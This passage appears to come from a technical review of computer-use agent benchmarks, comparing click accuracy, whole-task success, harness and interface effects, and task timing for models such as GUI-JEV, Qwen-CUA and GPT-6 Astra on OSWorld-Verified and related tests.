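The developer should compare the controls clicked, not their entry numbers, since entry 3 may become entry 17 after a shuffle. If the controls are numbered in list order, shuffling normally changes both a control's place and its number. To find out which of the two affects the model's choice, the developer can shuffle the list while keeping the old numbers, then change the numbers in a separate test.

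Accuracy alone can hide much of the effect of shuffling the list. If, across 500 screens, a shuffle turns 30 correct clicks into errors and corrects 20 others, accuracy falls by only two points even though at least 10% of clicks changed. Developers should report both numbers, along with how many clicks changed when they repeated the request without altering the list.

When the model also receives the screenshot, it may easily reject an invented look-alike entry that matches no control on the screen. The test should therefore use screens that already contain a real look-alike and compare lists with and without it. If the program draws identifiers on the screenshot, it must redraw them to match each renamed list.

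Researchers have run similar comparisons by changing the screen itself. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) varied the screen and the instruction separately in *GUI-Perturbed*, and found that setting the browser zoom to 70% reduced click accuracy. *RealGUINoise* (2026) pairs clean and noisy versions of 207 interactive tasks. Changing the order and names of the listed options on both versions of a screen would show whether noise makes an agent more sensitive to those changes.

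## Tests on whole tasks

Unlike a single-click benchmark, which ends after one answer, a whole-task benchmark gives the agent a running computer and a goal, and lets it work until it stops or reaches a limit on steps or time. Each click changes the next screenshot, so the agent has to continue from the results of its own mistakes. A program usually checks the final state, such as the contents of a saved file.

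Tests that check the final state give credit for any method that works. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on a task that involved tidying film titles in a spreadsheet. In one run, the model entered separate formulas for successive rows, which took seven rounds of actions. In another, it selected the whole range, entered one formula and saved, which took two rounds. Both runs got full credit.

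The main desktop benchmark for whole tasks is OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. The original has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, in programs such as Chrome, GIMP and LibreOffice. People completed 72.4% of them.

### How click errors add up

Suppose a task requires 20 clicks and the agent hits 97% of its targets. If misses are independent and any miss makes the task fail, the agent completes about 54% of such tasks (0.97²⁰). It would need to hit about 99.5% of its targets to complete 90% of them.

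Real agents usually do better than this because they can correct mistakes. If the agent notices and corrects four out of five misses, only 0.6% of its clicks are misses that go uncorrected, and it completes 0.994²⁰ ≈ 89% of tasks. It can also avoid some clicks, for example by pressing Ctrl+S instead of clicking the Save button.

Misses also aren't independent. Suppose an agent hits every target in nine tasks out of ten, but only 70% of targets in the tenth, which uses an unfamiliar program. Its average accuracy is 97%, and it completes about 90% of tasks because its misses are concentrated in tasks it would fail anyway.

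In Aggarwal and colleagues' repeated runs, errors clustered strongly by task. They ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks at its low reasoning setting. It fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. If every task had had the same chance of success and the runs had been independent, about 25 tasks would have passed every time and almost certainly none would have failed every time. Restarting a task therefore helped very little. One attempt completed 87.2% of tasks on average, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 88.0%.

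Errors still compound in long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of much longer workflows, the computer-use model Qwen-CUA fully completed 18.5% of tasks but scored 48.4% with partial credit, according to *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by the Qwen Team and XLANG Lab. The agent often did a good part of the work without finishing it. Its developers had trained it on human demonstrations that included recovery from errors, and rewarded it for the final state instead of for matching each recorded click.

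### GUI-JEV and frontier agents on OSWorld-Verified

GUI-JEV chooses a click position in a single pass. It can also choose to type, but it can't write the text, so Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write it for OSWorld-Verified. GUI-JEV still decided which actions to take and in what order.

With this help, GUI-JEV completed 62.33% of the 369 tasks (about 230), and Qwen-CUA completed 63.40% (about 234). Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the test doesn't show which system is better at completing tasks. GUI-JEV was 2.72 times as fast by the paper's timing measure. Some of GUI-JEV's success is also due to Sol, since in a spreadsheet task, for example, writing the right formula may be harder than clicking the right cell.

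A bigger difficulty is that Qwen-CUA's developers report that it scored 86.2% on the same benchmark, nearly 23 points higher than when Dong and colleagues ran it. Dong and colleagues don't discuss the gap. GUI-JEV roughly matched Qwen-CUA in their run, but it is 24 points behind the developers' figure.

The developers tested other models too, giving each one only screenshots and letting it act only by mouse and keyboard:

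| Agent | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6% |
| Qwen-CUA | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| People, on the original OSWorld | 72.4% |
| GUI-JEV, with Sol writing the text (Dong and colleagues' test) | 62.3% |

Newer models do better still. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each reached 91.6% with screenshots and free coordinates. They used 50 tasks chosen to represent a larger set of 295, left out tasks that depend on live websites, and gave partial credit, so this score isn't directly comparable with those in the table. But free coordinates clearly don't prevent an agent from completing most ordinary desktop tasks.

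### OSWorld-JEV, a test without typing

Dong and colleagues also built a benchmark of 129 tasks that an agent can complete without typing any text. Agents may use keyboard shortcuts and copy existing text, and the researchers confirmed that each task can be completed within these rules. One task is to apply a warning style to the overdue rows of a spreadsheet and leave the other rows alone. Another is to move only the approved cards on a project board from Inbox to Ready. A program checks for unwanted changes as well as the requested ones.

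GUI-JEV completed 48.84% of the tasks and Qwen-CUA 43.40%, or 63 tasks against 56. Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger general-purpose model, completed 101 tasks (78.29%), and Qwen3.8-27B completed 69. GUI-JEV ran with typing switched off, while these three models were free to type. The successes were spread very unevenly:

| Type of task | Tasks | GUI-JEV | Qwen-CUA | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 18 | 14 | 2 | 13 |
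| Files and information | 28 | 19 | 20 | 25 |
| Office editing | 23 | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| Image and video editing | 12 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Settings | 33 | 17 | 11 | 30 |
| Business records | 15 | 8 | 8 | 13 |

GUI-JEV's lead over Qwen-CUA comes entirely from shopping. On the other 111 tasks it completed 49 and Qwen-CUA completed 54.

The overall lead of seven tasks is also too small to rule out chance. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −7 to +18 percentage points. A paired test would need the result for each task, but the table above implies that GUI-JEV succeeded where Qwen-CUA failed on at least 18 tasks, and that the reverse happened on at least 11. Even if those were the only disagreements, tossing a coin for each would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

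GUI-JEV's training makes the comparison harder to interpret. In its last stage, the model learned from about 100,000 examples that Dong and colleagues describe as OSWorld-JEV training examples. They made these by varying the files, layouts and conditions of a set of starting tasks, then collecting successful runs. They don't state whether the starting tasks were separate from the 129 test tasks. If a training task used the same shop with different products, GUI-JEV could have learned where that shop puts its filters and buttons. Shopping is the obvious place to look for this effect, since every other model except Qwen3.8-Max completed at most two of those 18 tasks. The results don't prove any overlap, though, and training on similar tasks would be a good way to build an agent for a known set of programs.

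Leaving out typing also limits the benchmark to jobs such as sorting files or changing settings, and rules out jobs such as answering an email or filling in a new customer's details.

#### CUA-S1's near-zero scores

Dong and colleagues tested one other structured decision model, the 4-billion-parameter CUA-S1, on whole tasks. It completed 1% of OSWorld-Verified and none of OSWorld-JEV. It had hit only about 10% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, so poor clicking alone could explain most of its failures.

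A related model, cua-s1-forms, scores form elements that a separate program supplies as text. A desktop task requires far more, including navigating across programs and deciding when to stop. The result is evidence against using this version of CUA-S1 as a general desktop agent, but it is weak evidence about closed lists in general. On phones, *ScopeAct* used a list and succeeded in most tasks, but it relied on a larger model for planning and recovery.

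### Click scores and task success

The same models also took the single-click tests, and a high click score didn't always go with high task success. The table gives some of Dong and colleagues' results in percent.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld-JEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-JEV | 79.95 | 75.58 | 62.33 | 48.84 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 73.43 | 77.48 | 77.84 | 78.29 |
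| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 71.28 | 65.72 | 52.91 | 9.30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.40 | 64.50 | 39.10 | 19.40 |
| Qwen-CUA | 42.19 | 65.07 | 63.40 | 43.40 |
| MAI-Gym | 31.12 | 43.62 | 48.75 | 0.80 |

GUI-Owl scored 29 points higher than Qwen-CUA on ScreenSpot-Pro, but Qwen-CUA's task success rate was 10 points higher on OSWorld-Verified and 34 points higher on OSWorld-JEV. One reason is that ScreenSpot-Pro has unusually small targets, such as tiny icons in professional software. On OSWorld-G, which uses screenshots from OSWorld, both models scored about 65%, so GUI-Owl's advantage on small targets didn't carry over to the screens in these tasks. The difference in task success must therefore come mainly from something other than single-click accuracy. Qwen-CUA may have been better at planning, detecting mistakes or stopping when the task was done.

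Qwen-CUA's click score may also be lower than its true accuracy. It scored 73.98% on the easier ScreenSpot-v2, well below much smaller models, and an unsuitable prompt or coordinate format could have caused the low score.

A gain in click accuracy can bring a much smaller gain in task success. The last stage of GUI-JEV's training raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 4.18 points but its success rate on OSWorld-Verified by only 1.11 points, or about four tasks. Better clicking helps only in tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed because of a bad click, not in those where it misunderstands the goal or stops before saving.

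Still, an agent has to be able to click the right targets to complete tasks. No model in Dong and colleagues' tests combined very low accuracy on OSWorld-G with high task success. When accuracy isn't very low, developers can use single-click scores to find out why an agent fails, but they have to test it on the whole task to know whether it can complete it.

### Changing the interface and keeping the model

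Giving one model the same tasks through different interfaces is a cleaner test of the interface than comparing different models.

In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 55 OSWorld tasks while varying the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its screenshots, defines its actions and keeps its history. They tested 126 combinations of three action interfaces, three output formats, seven ways of keeping the history and two image sizes.

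One action interface has a single tool and takes a click position as a pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Another has a separate tool for each operation, and its click tool takes the horizontal and vertical positions as two whole numbers, in screenshot pixels. In one comparison the researchers changed only the interface, so the model always saw one screenshot and could give at most 50 responses. The table shows average scores in percent.

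| Model | One tool, positions from 0 to 999 | Separate tools, positions in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 81.64 | 28.90 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.72 | 87.66 |

Each model scores very well with one interface and poorly with the other. These differences are too large to plausibly come from the choice of 55 tasks, although the researchers ran each task only once per combination. They also appear in the average over 18 matched settings, where moving to separate tools raised Kimi K3's score by 38.5 points and lowered Qwen3.8 Flash Next's by 34.5.

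Many of the failures were unrelated to seeing the target. In a task that required inserting an audio file into a presentation, Qwen3.8 Flash Next wrote x=[780] and y=[126] when the tool required plain numbers. The program rejected this and repeated the request without explaining the problem. After three invalid answers, the task ended with a score of zero before the agent had clicked anything. With separate tools, 20 of this model's 55 tasks ended because of repeated format errors and another 16 reached the limit of 50 responses, compared with two each under the other interface.

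When the model's first answer was in an invalid format, Zhao and colleagues repeated the request with an error message, and the model gave a valid answer within three attempts in 98.7% of cases. But in tasks with at least one such recovery, the agent got full credit 54% of the time.

Choosing from a list or restricting the output format would rule out such errors, but the strongest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, did well in most combinations anyway. It averaged 88.3% over all 126, and its average score was between 84% and 94% in the middle 80% of them.

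The study doesn't show which part of an interface matters most. The tools differ in names, arguments and operations as well as coordinates, and none of the three interfaces uses a closed list of positions. Other parts of the harness also had large effects. When models had only one screenshot, replacing the full history with short descriptions of earlier actions lowered all eight average scores, by 7 to 24 points. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 71.9% with 1280 × 720 pixel screenshots and 54.4% with 1920 × 1080 ones, although the desktop stayed the same size.

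Effects of this size could easily explain Qwen-CUA's two very different scores on OSWorld-Verified. They also mean a developer can't assume a model will match its published score in a new product.

#### Taking away the element's position

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) varied how the screen position for an action was found, which is closer to the subject of candidate lists. Its benchmark has 152 tasks in Android applications for shopping, maps, travel and social media. In one setting, the agent chose an action from the screenshot and the program took the position from the application's description of its elements. In the other, the agent had to work out the position from the screenshot alone.

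| Model | Position from the element description | Position from the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.26% | 45.33% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 59.87% | 56.58% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost 35 percentage points of task success, while AgentCPM-GUI, a smaller model trained to operate phone interfaces, lost only about three. Gemini often identified the right control but not its location, and the element's stored position made up for that. Looking up positions is clearly worthwhile for a model with this weakness.

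The result is less relevant to current models. Gemini 3.8 Flash writes its own coordinates and reached 91.6% in Aggarwal and colleagues' desktop tests. The benchmarks differ, so the scores don't measure the improvement exactly, but poor coordinates now limit Google's models far less.

D-GARA also tests recovery by interrupting tasks with permission requests, low-battery warnings and crashes. When the models had positions from the element description, interruptions reduced Gemini's success rate from 80.26% to 68.42%. AgentCPM-GUI, which depended less on supplied positions, fell much further, from 59.87% to 26.97%.

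Many agents handled an interruption by closing it. Performance fell sharply when Chen and colleagues removed that option, so that the agent had to, for example, install an update and find its way back. Of the tasks it could complete without an interruption, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96% when the message had two buttons and 41% when it had only the button for the harder option. A candidate list would contain that button in either case. The difficulty comes after the click, when the agent has to return to its original task.

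In another case, GPT-4o reopened an application after a crash and returned to the search page. It then clicked the search button without re-entering the search term, apparently because its history showed that it had already entered it. The click was accurate, but the search box no longer contained the right text.

### Where a task's time goes

A faster click decision shortens a task only if the agent doesn't lose the saved time elsewhere. On OSWorld-JEV, GUI-JEV took 1.65 seconds per step, 4.30 times as fast as Qwen-CUA. But time per step isn't enough to tell how long a whole task takes, because each GUI-JEV step can contain up to four actions and a less capable agent may need more steps.

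Aggarwal and colleagues therefore timed each task from the moment the agent received the instruction until it stopped. They used the same virtual machines for every agent and excluded the time needed to set up and check the task. These are some of the results on their 50 OSWorld tasks:

| Agent and reasoning setting | Score | Average time | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 |
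| GPT-6 Astra, highest tested | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 |

At its low setting, GPT-6 Astra performed about 19 actions per task but sent them in only six rounds. It might click a field, type a word and press Enter before receiving a new screenshot. When the researchers limited Astra to one action per response at its highest tested setting, its score stayed at 91.6% but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

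Batching reduces waiting time as well as model time. The usual test software takes two to three seconds to perform an action and return the next screenshot, mostly because it has a built-in two-second pause. An agent that chose each of 20 clicks in half a second and performed them one at a time would spend 10 seconds choosing and about 50 seconds waiting.

However, removing the pause can make tasks take longer. The researchers built a version that returned screenshots within a few hundredths of a second. It cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but Astra's average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Screenshots sometimes arrived before the program had reacted. In one task, Astra opened the Save As dialog, received a screenshot without it, and requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. A candidate list built from the first screenshot would lack the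 dialog's buttons, as happens when a program reads an accessibility tree too early.

Thinking less before each action can also make the whole task slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task and scored 33.6% at its low reasoning setting, compared with 268 seconds and 57.6% at medium. At the low setting it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations, and needed 56 model responses per task, compared with 33 at medium. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on these tasks at both settings, but took almost twice as long at medium.
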